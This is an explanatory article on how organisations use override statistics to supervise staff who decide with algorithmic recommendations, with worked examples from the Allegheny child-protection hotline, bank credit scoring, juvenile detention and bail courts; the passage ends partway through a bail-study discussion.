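# Using aggregate override statistics to supervise the use of automated decision support

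## What is recorded when people decide with an algorithm's recommendation in front of them?

A decision-support tool is software that scores a case or recommends an action, while a person makes the decision. Child-protection hotline staff use these tools to choose which reports to investigate, judges use them in bail hearings, and loan officers have used credit scores for more than half a century. The recommended action usually depends on whether the score passes a threshold. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.

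Organisations that run these tools keep a log of recommendations and decisions. Managers mostly see totals from that log, such as how many recommendations the tool made in a quarter and how many of them staff overrode, perhaps split by office or client group. These totals appeal to supervisors because nobody can reread every case. But an override count depends on what the log records, and most logs record less about each decision than a manager might assume.

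### One referral, from the call to the log

Researchers have studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool unusually closely since Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced it at its child-protection hotline in August 2016. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), state law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate reports of a more general risk of harm, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the tool supports only that choice.

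For each child in the household, the software pulls records from the county's data warehouse, including earlier referrals, jail records and juvenile probation records. It uses these to estimate the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Staff see the highest score of any child on the referral.

Whether the software sets a default decision depends on the score and the children's ages. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes the rules in force at the time. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the home is under 16, the label "high-risk protocol" replaces the number on the screen, and the software sets the decision to "screen in", the county's term for opening an investigation. If the score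 is 1 to 12 and every child is aged seven or older, a "low-risk protocol" applies, and the software sets the decision to "screen out". In all other cases, the software shows the number and sets no default. Supervisors may override either default, and regularly do.

In a hypothetical referral, a teacher reports that two siblings, aged nine and thirteen, keep arriving at school hungry. The call screener records the allegation, checks the names against county records, adds the other members of the household, rates risk and safety, and runs the tool. The younger child scores 13 and the older one 18, so the family's score is 18. The high-risk protocol applies, and the recommendation is to investigate. But the screener proposes to screen out the referral because the teacher said that an aunt moved in last week and now feeds the children. The supervisor agrees. Because investigation is the default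 for this referral, the supervisor must follow an override procedure and justify the decision in writing. The log then contains the recommendation to investigate, the decision not to, and the reason.

Had the older child scored 16, the same conversation and the same decision would have left no override in the log at all.

### The two-by-two table and its rates

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 referrals in a quarter, and a tool recommends investigating 300 of them and not investigating the other 700. Staff close 60 of the 300 without investigating. These are lenient overrides, meaning decisions milder than the recommendation. Staff also investigate 70 of the 700. These are restrictive overrides, meaning decisions harsher or more intrusive than the recommendation.

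| | Investigated | Not investigated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advised investigating | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Tool advised not investigating | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that staff could have overridden. There are three of them here:

- Lenient override rate = lenient overrides ÷ recommendations to investigate = 60 ÷ 300 = 20%
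- Restrictive override rate = restrictive overrides ÷ recommendations not to investigate = 70 ÷ 700 = 10%
- Overall override rate = all overrides ÷ all recommendations = 130 ÷ 1,000 = 13%

Staff made more restrictive overrides than lenient ones, but they were twice as likely to override a recommendation to investigate as one not to. A report that gives only counts or only rates will show only one of these patterns.

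The overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by how often the tool makes each recommendation: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. If the tool had advised investigating 600 referrals instead of 300, the overall rate would have been 16%, even if staff had treated each kind of advice the same way as before.

The bottom row of the table is the part most likely to reach a senior manager, and it is the most misleading. Although 130 families received a different decision from the one the tool advised, the row suggests near-perfect agreement, with 310 investigations where the tool recommended 300. The two kinds of override almost cancelled out (300 − 60 + 70 = 310), and the totals show only the difference between the two counts. Ten restrictive overrides and no lenient ones would also give 310 investigations, as would 310 restrictive and 300 lenient ones, even though staff would then have gone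 against the tool 610 times in 1,000.

The same four cells also give percentages that measure other things. Staff went against the tool's advice in 70 of the 310 investigations (23%), and the tool had advised investigating 60 of the 690 closed referrals (9%). Neither figure is an override rate, because the denominators count staff decisions rather than the tool's recommendations. If a percentage of overrides is reported without its denominator, readers can't tell which of these it is.

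The denominator is harder to choose in real data because many cases have no recommendation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince give figures for Allegheny from October 2019 onwards, counting each child once per "episode", meaning a referral or a cluster of referrals within 14 days of one another. The high-risk default covered 5,113 of these child-episodes, and staff screened in 81.85%, so the lenient override rate was about 18%. The low-risk default covered 1,741, and staff screened in 19.47%, which is the restrictive override rate. The two defaults together had 1,267 overrides in 6,854 child-episodes, or 18.5%. Dividing by all 20,114 child-episodes instead gives 6.3%, which understates the override rate because roughly two-thirds of them had no default to override.

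De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, faced the same problem with the county's decisions from 2016 and 2017. They dropped the 7.5% of referrals for which the tool showed no score, then the 19% that the law required the county to investigate, then 19% of the remainder because those referrals concerned investigations already under way. Screeners had both a score and a decision to make only in the referrals that were left, roughly six in ten.

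### The same rates in lending, and a different "override" in hospitals

Banks measured overrides long before child-protection agencies did, and their vocabulary is still useful. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, defines two rates around the cutoff score:

- High-side override rate = applicants declined with scores above the cutoff ÷ all applicants scoring above the cutoff
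- Low-side override rate = applicants approved with scores below the cutoff ÷ all applicants scoring below the cutoff

A high credit score means low risk, so the recommendation above the cutoff is to lend. A high-side override refuses someone the model recommended accepting and is therefore restrictive, while a low-side override is lenient. At the hotline, a high score means high risk, so the overrides above the threshold are the 60 lenient ones. Because "high-side" and "low-side" have opposite meanings in the two settings, there is good reason to describe overrides by their effect on the person concerned. In a bail court, for example, releasing a defendant whom the tool recommended detaining is a lenient override whichever way the scores run.

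The bulletin sorts overrides by cause. Policy overrides apply management's special rules for certain kinds of application. Informational overrides are based on facts not included in the model, such as large deposits the applicant keeps at the bank. Intuitive overrides are based on "gut feeling".

The distinction matters for supervision because a policy override does not reflect a worker's disagreement with the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that from July 2019, Allegheny County policy sent almost every new referral on a family with an open case to a full investigation, and that such families made up 15% of the child-episodes in their data. For these families, the policy would produce a restrictive override where the low-risk default applied and an agreement where the high-risk default applied, whatever the screener thought of the score. The rates of 18% and 19% above therefore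 mix people's judgements with the effects of the policy.

Information and intuition are harder to tell apart. The fact that the aunt moved in last week is information. A caller's evasive tone might be either, depending largely on how the worker describes it. Many systems have a field for a reason code, a category the worker selects to explain the override. This code records the explanation the worker chose to give.

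Hospitals generally use the word "override" for something narrower. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly, and a doctor who dismisses the warning and prescribes anyway has overridden it. The denominator of the override rate is the number of warnings shown. If the software shows no warning and the doctor decides against the drug, nobody counts an override, so the other row of the table has no counterpart. A hospital's override rate therefore does not measure the same behaviour as the hotline's overall 13%, and the two should not be compared directly.

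### What the log can miss

An override log compares a recommendation with a decision and takes the recommendation as given, although staff can influence it. Screeners in Allegheny cannot alter a score by hand, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), but they enter the details of the referral and add children to it, and the highest score among those children is the one used. Some screeners have also rerun the tool with slightly different data, apparently to work out how it calculates scores. If the log keeps only the last run, an entry that looks like agreement may follow an earlier run with a different recommendation. The OCC identified a similar problem in banks, where staff might characterise credit information subjectively before entering it, or help one applicant but not another to improve an application. A loan officer who can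 get an applicant past the cutoff in these ways does not need to override the recommendation.

The recommendation in the log may also differ from the one on the screen. During the tool's first period of use, a fault fed it wrong values for some inputs, so some of the scores screeners saw were wrong. An analyst who later recalculates scores from corrected data and compares them with the decisions will count overrides of recommendations that nobody saw. Even the displayed score was not enough to reconstruct the recommendation in those years. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the tool displayed the higher of two models' scores, one for removal from home and one for a repeat referral, but based the flag for a "mandatory" investigation on the removal model alone, so a family could have a displayed score of 19 and no flag.

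Accounts of the workflow differ on when the worker makes up their mind. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who made a recommendation and then ran the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which draws on observations of screeners and supervisors at work, describes screeners who ran the tool first and used the score in making their recommendation. If the screener decided before seeing the score, agreement means that two assessments happened to coincide. If the screener saw the score first, agreement may mean that the score persuaded them, or that they accepted it without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. All of these cases look the same in the log, and in the running example they would all be among the 870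 decisions that matched the recommendation.

Practice also seems to have varied between screeners. Eighteen screeners answered a survey for Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), and three of those who did not use the score to inform their recommendation explained that they had formed the recommendation before running the tool. The software locked screeners' risk and safety ratings once the score appeared, which preserved one record of their earlier judgement, but one respondent wanted the lock removed.

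Screeners sometimes made the early judgement because of their workload. In late 2017, the hotline was short of staff and receiving more calls than usual, so its screeners sorted incoming reports into three piles (serious, possibly serious, probably not serious) before running any scores. Some reports in the last pile scored as high risk a week or two later. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admits that it had no monitoring to catch this and was lucky to notice. The problem would not have been visible in a log that left out the times of the score and the decision.

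Override rates also depend on how scores in the middle of the range are treated. Cheng and colleagues treat scores of 15 to 20 as advice to investigate, 1 to 9 as advice not to, and 10 to 14 as no recommendation, based on their reading of how staff understood the scores. The county's formal defaults cover less of the range, so the same decisions yield different override rates under the two schemes. Some banks likewise sent applicants with middling scores, for example between 190 and 210, to an analyst and left them out of the override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and wanted the upper score, 210, to serve as the cutoff, because a bank most needs to know how well its scorecard works on marginal applicants. The concern is sound, but this cutoff makes every approval in the band an override, even though the bank had asked its analysts to use their own judgement there. Counting the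 middle band separately would keep those cases in the statistics without treating them as overrides.

Finally, more than one person may contribute to a decision. In Allegheny the screener proposes an action and the supervisor makes the final decision, and Kawakami and colleagues note that the supervisor may disagree with the screener, with the score or with both. If the tool advises investigating, the screener proposes closing the referral and the supervisor insists on an investigation, the log shows no override, although the screener disagreed with the tool. If the screener instead proposes investigating and the supervisor closes the referral, the log shows a lenient override, and a report that sorts cases by screener will attribute it to someone who proposed the opposite. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar tool in a county where workers saw the scores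 only in team meetings and decided together which families to investigate, so an override there cannot be attributed to a single worker.

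## What does a high or low override rate mean?

At the hotline in the running example, staff overrode 13% of the tool's recommendations. This could mean that capable staff were correcting a weak tool or that careless staff were rejecting good recommendations. A manager who guesses wrong will try to fix the wrong thing. A very low rate is just as ambiguous, because staff may rarely override a tool either because it is accurate or because they have stopped checking its recommendations.

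### What pushes the rate up or down

The simplest explanation for a high override rate is that the tool is often wrong. Staff may also have information the software lacks, such as news that an aunt has moved in, so they may have good reason to override even a well-built tool often. Or they may reject sound advice because they distrust the tool, perhaps after one memorable failure. Policy overrides, such as those on Allegheny families with open cases, can raise the rate too.

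Overrides in juvenile detention can have more mundane causes. The Annie E. Casey Foundation (2006) wrote a guide for counties in its Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative, a US programme that aims to lock up fewer young people before their cases reach court. Intake staff fill in a form that gives points for the alleged offence and the young person's record. A total at or above the cutoff means "detain", a total in the middle of the range means an alternative such as home confinement, and a lower total means "release". Detaining someone who scores below the cutoff is a restrictive override, called a "detain override".

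The foundation traces high override rates to causes ranging from "staff defiance of the risk-screening process" to parents who arrive late or refuse to come. A screener may agree with a fourteen-year-old's low score and still detain them because no adult is there to collect them. Some counties assigned young people with middling scores to home confinement before they had a programme for it, and staff who were reluctant to send them straight home detained them instead. Retraining the screeners would not prevent overrides like these, but opening the programme might.

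The override rate also depends on the form's design. Many forms let screeners add points for aggravating circumstances, such as intoxication on arrival, or subtract them for mitigating ones, such as regular school attendance. According to the Annie E. Casey Foundation, aggravating points tend to reduce overrides, because screeners can put their concerns into the score. In Multnomah County, Oregon, screeners could add up to 10 points or subtract up to 9, while Santa Clara County, California, capped the adjustment at 3 either way. Multnomah screeners therefore had more room to detain someone without an override, so the two counties could make identical decisions but report different override rates.

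At the other extreme, Polish jobcentres began in 2014 to use software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the belief in objectivity is automation bias in the strict sense. Training in critical thinking won't help a clerk who spots a mistake but keeps quiet for fear of a reprimand, because that clerk has already scrutinised the output well enough.

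Procedure can also make agreement the easier choice. The Annie E. Casey Foundation advises counties to require a written reason and a supervisor's signature for every detain override, whereas following the score requires neither. These controls should discourage careless overrides but may also discourage some good ones, and the override rate falls in both cases.

### The arithmetic of the rate

A little algebra shows how much a single rate leaves open. Suppose every recommendation is either right or wrong, and let:

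- e = the tool's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong
- s = the share of those errors that staff catch and override
- f = the share of the tool's correct recommendations that staff overturn

Every override is either a caught error or an overturned correct recommendation. Caught errors make up e·s of all recommendations, and overturned correct ones make up (1 − e)·f. The override rate r is their sum:

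r = e·s + (1 − e)·f

If there are only two possible decisions, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, and overriding a right one always produces an error. The errors that remain after staff have decided are the ones they missed plus the ones they introduced:

Final error rate = e·(1 − s) + (1 − e)·f

Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases (e = 10%). One team catches 60 of the 100 errors (s = 60%) and overturns 45 of the 900 correct recommendations (f = 5%). The team makes 105 overrides, a rate of 10.5%. It misses 40 errors and introduces 45, so the final error rate is 8.5%, slightly lower than the tool's 10%.

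A second team can't tell good recommendations from bad and overrides 10.5% of each (s = f = 10.5%), so its override rate is also 10.5%. On average, it misses 89.5 errors and introduces 94.5, which gives a final error rate of 18.4%. That is nearly double the tool's own error rate, but a report of override rates would show no difference between the two teams.

Combining the two equations gives a more revealing version:

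Final error rate = e + r − 2·e·s

For a given tool and override rate, the effect of overriding on the number of errors depends on e·s, the rate of correct overrides. Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first team 57% were right, and in the second 10%. This condition is harder to meet when the tool is more accurate. With e = 10%, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so staff must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The first team was twelve times as likely.

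Low rates are just as uninformative. The table adds two more teams, each with an override rate of about 3%.

| | e | s | f | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective staff | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Indiscriminate staff | 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 18.4% |
| Strong tool, attentive staff | 3% | 80% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weak tool, passive staff | 15% | 16% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 13.2% |

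In 1,000 cases, each of the last two teams makes about 24 good overrides and 6 bad ones. Someone who reviewed only the overrides would rate the two teams equally. But the attentive team accepted about 6 wrong recommendations, while the passive team accepted 126.

The override rate, r, is more useful if the manager has an independent estimate of the tool's error rate, e. The final error rate is at least the gap between the two. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and staff override 1% of its recommendations, at least 9% of final decisions are wrong because staff accepted the tool's errors. If they override 30%, at least 20% are wrong because staff overrode correct recommendations. When r and e are close, the manager can learn very little from the gap. With e = 10% and r = 10.5%, the final error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20.5%.

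The same reasoning applies separately to each row of the hotline's table. Staff overrode 20% of the recommendations to investigate and 10% of the recommendations not to, which could reflect the tool's error rates rather than a bias towards closing referrals. Suppose that 90 of the 300 recommendations to investigate and 40 of the 700 recommendations not to were wrong, and that staff caught half the errors in each row. They then made 45 correct overrides in the first row and 20 in the second. The remaining 15 lenient and 50 restrictive overrides were mistakes, so staff overturned about 7% of the correct recommendations to investigate and 8% of the correct recommendations not to. On these figures, staff treated the two kinds of advice almost identically, and the override rates differed because the tool's error rates did. Half of the 130 overrides were right, so overriding left the total number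 of errors unchanged at 130.

This analysis makes some strong assumptions. It supposes that each case has a right answer, though people may reasonably disagree about whether a report of hungry children warrants an investigation. It also gives all errors equal weight, so closing a referral on a child who is later injured counts the same as a needless visit. The formula for final errors doesn't hold if there are more than two options, because staff may replace one wrong choice with another. Finally, e, s and f are averages that can move together. Staff who learn that a tool has improved may check it less carefully, so that s falls along with e and some of the benefit of the better tool is lost.

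### How American bank regulators changed their minds

Banks have had longer than most organisations to consider what a high override rate means, and their regulators have given different answers. In its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the OCC told national banks to set a policy on maximum override rates. It gave no figure but noted that vendors' scorecard manuals prescribed a reasonable level. The OCC was concerned that lenders who overrode too freely would defeat the model's purpose, and said that if a scorecard reflected the risks a bank wanted to take, staff should depart from it only with considerable caution.

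The OCC thought the right ceiling for overrides depended on the loan product and on whether the bank used the score as an aid to judgement or as part of an automated system. It accepted a temporary rise in overrides while a bank moved from judgement to automation and staff gained confidence in the scores. It expected banks to track all overrides by reason, check that they complied with policy, follow how the loans performed, and phase out any kind of override they could not show to be effective. It also wanted banks to watch the level of overrides for signs that a model was missing something important, an idea that later became central.

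The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) treats an override primarily as evidence that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended. It describes a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model's performance, as "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the original guidance jointly in 2011 (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve), and it covers all kinds of bank models. The FDIC, which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes.

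In 1997 the OCC was concerned mostly with f, the good recommendations that staff might spoil. By 2011 the regulators were concerned mostly with e. Of their two warning signs, the stronger is overrides that consistently improve results, which are good evidence that staff know something the model does not capture. A high override rate alone is weaker evidence, since the indiscriminate team in the example could produce one with any model. Redeveloping the model does not always solve the problem, because the bank may have no data on what staff know. For example, loan officers may succeed because of what applicants tell them in conversation.

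Lopsided rates can also reflect users' incentives. The 2011 guidance notes that users are less likely to challenge an output that works to their advantage, and the FDIC told banks to examine the motives behind users' objections. A lender whose bonus depends on the number of loans made has little reason to question an approval, so a low rate of high-side overrides might reflect how the lender is paid more than how well the scorecard works. Similarly, a team at the hotline under pressure to clear its queue might accept every recommendation to close a referral and look hard for reasons to reject other recommendations.

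The regulators have since withdrawn both documents. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance covers monitoring and user feedback but does not mention overrides. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinded the OCC's version of the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin, including the appendix that gave advice on override levels.

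The omission of overrides may not mean much, because the new text is shorter and more general throughout, and the agencies wanted banks to fit their practices to their own risks. It sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its section on monitoring still calls for evaluating whether models perform as expected, and a bank could hardly do that well for a lending model without looking at what its lenders override. But a bank that wants a maximum override rate can no longer cite the 1997 bulletin as a reason for having one, and now has to justify the number itself.

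### Where numerical benchmarks came from

Juvenile detention has numerical benchmarks for override rates. The Annie E. Casey Foundation attributes the best-known one to the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organisation. It proposed that staff should override the score to detain no more than 15% of the young people whose scores qualified them for release or an alternative to detention. The foundation set no formal limit, but its advisers generally recommended a maximum of 15–20% and treated anything over 25% as a sign that the screening system needed immediate repair. New sites often began with rates above 50%.

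The guide offers no study showing that counties below 15% made better decisions than counties above it. The 15% ceiling makes more sense as a policy tool. The initiative's purpose was to reduce detention, and the ceiling applies only to overrides that increase it. The guide even encourages counties with many detain overrides to balance them with more release overrides. A county that wants to detain fewer low-risk teenagers has a good reason to adopt such a limit, but that reason does not apply when a hotline manager uses the 15% limit for overrides in both directions.

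Local judges, prosecutors, defenders and probation staff designed these forms by consensus, and counties rarely checked afterwards how well the scores predicted failure. Two early studies, in San Francisco and in Broward County, Florida, had encouraging results. More than 94% of released young people had no new arrest before their court dates, and more than 94% appeared in court. Elsewhere, managers held staff to within 15% of a score whose error rate, e, nobody had measured. Without e, the override rate can't show whether the staff or the form was at fault.

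A benchmark can help a county spot a high override rate, but the county can miss the problem if it uses the wrong denominator. In a 2005 field test in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, staff screened 307 young people. Of these, 115 scored below the cutoff for detention and had no special reason to be detained, such as a warrant. Staff detained 73 of the 115, an override rate of 64%. Dividing by all 307 would have given 24%, just under the level that the Annie E. Casey Foundation says should cause alarm. The foundation warns against dividing by everyone screened, which it says some sites routinely did.

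Clark County's 64% override rate is fairly strong evidence that many young people were detained needlessly. If its low scorers resembled the young people in the two early studies, no more than about 12% of them would have failed in either way, so at least 52 of every 100 were detained needlessly. They may have been different, since the studies followed only people whom staff had released, and Clark County's screeners may have picked out riskier ones to hold. But the low scorers would have had to be several times riskier to justify a 64% rate. The foundation offers a more ordinary explanation, that screeners are often slow to adapt to new override criteria.

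Local definitions can also change the rate. A further 130 of the 307 were special or mandatory detention cases, which were left out of the override calculation. A county that lengthens its list of mandatory cases can lower its override rate while detaining the same people. Counties also differ on when detention starts. Some allow a grace period of four or six hours and count a low-scoring person who goes home within that time as released. The Annie E. Casey Foundation objects to extending the grace period to cover an overnight stay.

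In California, the benchmark has an even weaker basis. Counties there use Structured Decision Making, a set of standard assessment forms for child-welfare work, and a range of 5–10% has served as a guide to how often staff should override the forms' recommendations. The range came from the counties' average performance in 2015, not from evidence that counties within it protected children better. If most counties were accepting poor recommendations that year, the range would make that the standard. It can still help identify a county that differs greatly from its neighbours, provided they all calculate the rate in the same way.

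Even a well-founded benchmark for one tool would not apply to another. Staff who made no mistakes would override every error and nothing else, so their override rate would equal the tool's error rate, which might be 3% for one tool and 30% for another. If a county lowered its threshold for investigating families, the mix of errors in its recommendations would change, and so would the ideal rates for lenient and restrictive overrides.

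### Automation bias and token review

Psychologists have good experimental evidence that people accept bad advice from machines. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, with all the instruments they needed to notice events themselves. Some students also had an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

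Professionals can also override indiscriminately. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The least experienced radiologists disagreed with the suggestions often enough to look independent, but they rejected about a fifth of the correct ones and corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones, which is close to the indiscriminate team in the table.

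Experiments like these show that automation bias could occur in a given workplace, but not that it explains a given low override rate. Allegheny's tool displayed some wrong scores in its early period, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found a partial counterexample there: screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

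Data-protection authorities care about low override rates because of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could escape this rule by having an employee click "approve" on everything, so the European authorities' joint guidelines on automated decisions require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

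A very low override rate, meaning that reviewers almost always agree with the system, is one of the few visible signs of token review. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK Information Commissioner's Office tells organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject a system's output. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put this idea into law with a test of "meaningful human involvement". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, raised similar concerns about nominal oversight in a 2025 paper.

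The EU's highest court came close to treating lenders' agreement with a credit score as decisive in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court held that when a lender draws strongly on such a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even though the lender is the one that formally refuses the loan.

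The British formulation seems better for supervisors because routine agreement leads them to ask how reviewers reached their decisions, and the organisation then has to show them. An excellent tool with diligent reviewers would also produce near-total agreement, and it would be perverse to make those reviewers overturn good recommendations to show that they were paying attention. But such an organisation should have other evidence to offer, such as the time reviewers spend on a case, the records they open, and how they handle known errors deliberately added to the queue.

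### Rates from the field

Published override rates range from under 1% to over 90%. The lowest rates come from settings where a person looks at a score and may change it, and the highest come from warnings that interrupt a doctor's work.

| Setting | What counts as an override | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polish jobcentres, after 2014 | Clerk changes the jobseeker's profile | 0.58% |
| Catalan prisons, reported in 2021 | Staff change the assessed risk level | 3.2% |
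| Spanish police, audited in 2022 | Officer raises the assessed risk level | about 5% |
| Allegheny hotline, from October 2019 | Staff override a default decision | 18.5% |
| Clark County detention, 2005 | Staff detain a young person who scored below the cutoff | 64% |
| Hospital drug-safety alerts, reviewed in 2006 | Doctor dismisses the warning | 49–96% |

The Spanish police figure concerns VioGén, a national system that estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, found that officers kept the software's assessment in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so every override was restrictive. The nearest equivalent to VioGén's 5% override rate is therefore the hotline's restrictive rate of 10%, and a comparison with the hotline's overall rate of 13% would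 exaggerate the difference. RisCanvi, the Catalan system, assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending and similar outcomes, and officials use it in decisions about parole. A wrong assessment can lead officials to keep a prisoner inside for no good reason or to release someone dangerous.

The Polish override rate of 0.58% is the hardest to defend. If clerks had corrected every mistake and introduced none, it would mean that a short questionnaire and a formula had placed more than 99 in 100 unemployed people correctly. If the software was wrong even 5% of the time, at least 4.4% of the people profiled ended up in the wrong group. This calculation requires only a rough estimate of the software's error rate, e, and no information about how individual clerks behaved. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling.

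A high override rate can be appropriate for drug-safety alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) collected studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings. In a bank, a rate of 96% would suggest that the scoring model had failed. But prescribing software typically warns about any combination of drugs that might interact, including many that a doctor has prescribed safely for years. If nine in ten warnings are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who made no mistakes would override 90% of them. However, doctors who dismiss warnings all day may also dismiss the relevant ones, and finding out whether they do requires experts to review individual cases.

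## Did the overrides improve the decisions?

An override improves a decision if the case turns out better than it would have under the recommendation. Override performance is the difference between these two outcomes. It is hard to measure because each case gets only one decision, so nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

### The families nobody investigated

Suppose the hotline checks how many of its 310 investigations were "substantiated", meaning that investigators found enough evidence of abuse or neglect. Investigators substantiated 120 of the 240 reports that the tool had recommended investigating (50%) and 21 of the 70 that staff investigated against its advice (30%).

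By overriding the tool, staff replaced 60 families that it would have sent to investigators with 70 that it would not have. To judge whether restrictive overrides waste investigators' time, a manager should therefore compare the 30% with the rate that investigators would have found among those 60. The 240 families are the wrong comparison, because staff and the tool agreed about them and they would have been investigated anyway.

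If that rate were 20%, the 60 families would include 12 substantiated reports:

| | Investigations | Substantiated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's decisions | 310 | 120 + 21 = 141 |
| Tool's recommendations | 300 | 120 + 12 = 132 |

Staff found nine more cases than the tool would have, but carried out ten more investigations. The comparison is fairer if the tool's threshold is lowered until it also recommends 310 investigations. If two of the ten extra families had a substantiated report, the tool's total would rise to 134, still seven fewer than the staff's. So the overrides helped, even though 30% looked low compared with 50%.

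The 20% is made up, and the hotline can't look up the real figure. Substantiation is a selectively observed outcome, meaning that it is seen only when staff make a particular decision. If none of the 60 reports were true, following the tool's recommendations would have led to 120 substantiated reports, 21 fewer than staff's decisions did. If all 60 were true, it would have led to 180, which is 39 more. Even with complete records of every investigation, the manager can't tell whether overriding helped or did harm.

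Bail courts and banks see outcomes only after lenient overrides, whereas the hotline sees them only after restrictive ones. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it lends. The OCC's old advice to follow how overridden loans performed could therefore work only for low-side overrides, since an applicant the bank refused has no repayment record. Staff may also learn a lopsided lesson, because events can prove a judge wrong for releasing someone against the tool's advice but not for detaining someone.

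Some outcomes can be observed whatever staff decide. The hotline could count how many of the 60 families were the subject of a new report within six months. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the original decision can affect the result. An investigation might have brought the family help that prevented a second report, or it might have made teachers and doctors more watchful and so prompted one. The rate of new reports can serve as a warning sign, but it can't replace the missing 20%.

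### Estimating the missing outcomes in bail cases

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) is one of the most detailed studies of override performance. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and releasing everyone else. Judges detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

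A judge might override the tool because they want to release more or fewer people in general, or because they disagree about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about risk tests the judge's skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

Effect of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the court had released the same share of people, choosing those with the lowest scores

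Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order scores zero. A positive score means the judge picked worse than the tool did.

Court records give the first rate but not the second, because the judge detained some of the low scorers and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers filled this gap using the way the court assigned judges. Judges worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at about the same time, the assignment of judges was close to random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people.

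If a judge released every defendant scoring below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the true rate for the whole group. Because the other judges see similar people, that rate would apply to their cases too. Few judges are that lenient, but many come close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate at that point was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing.

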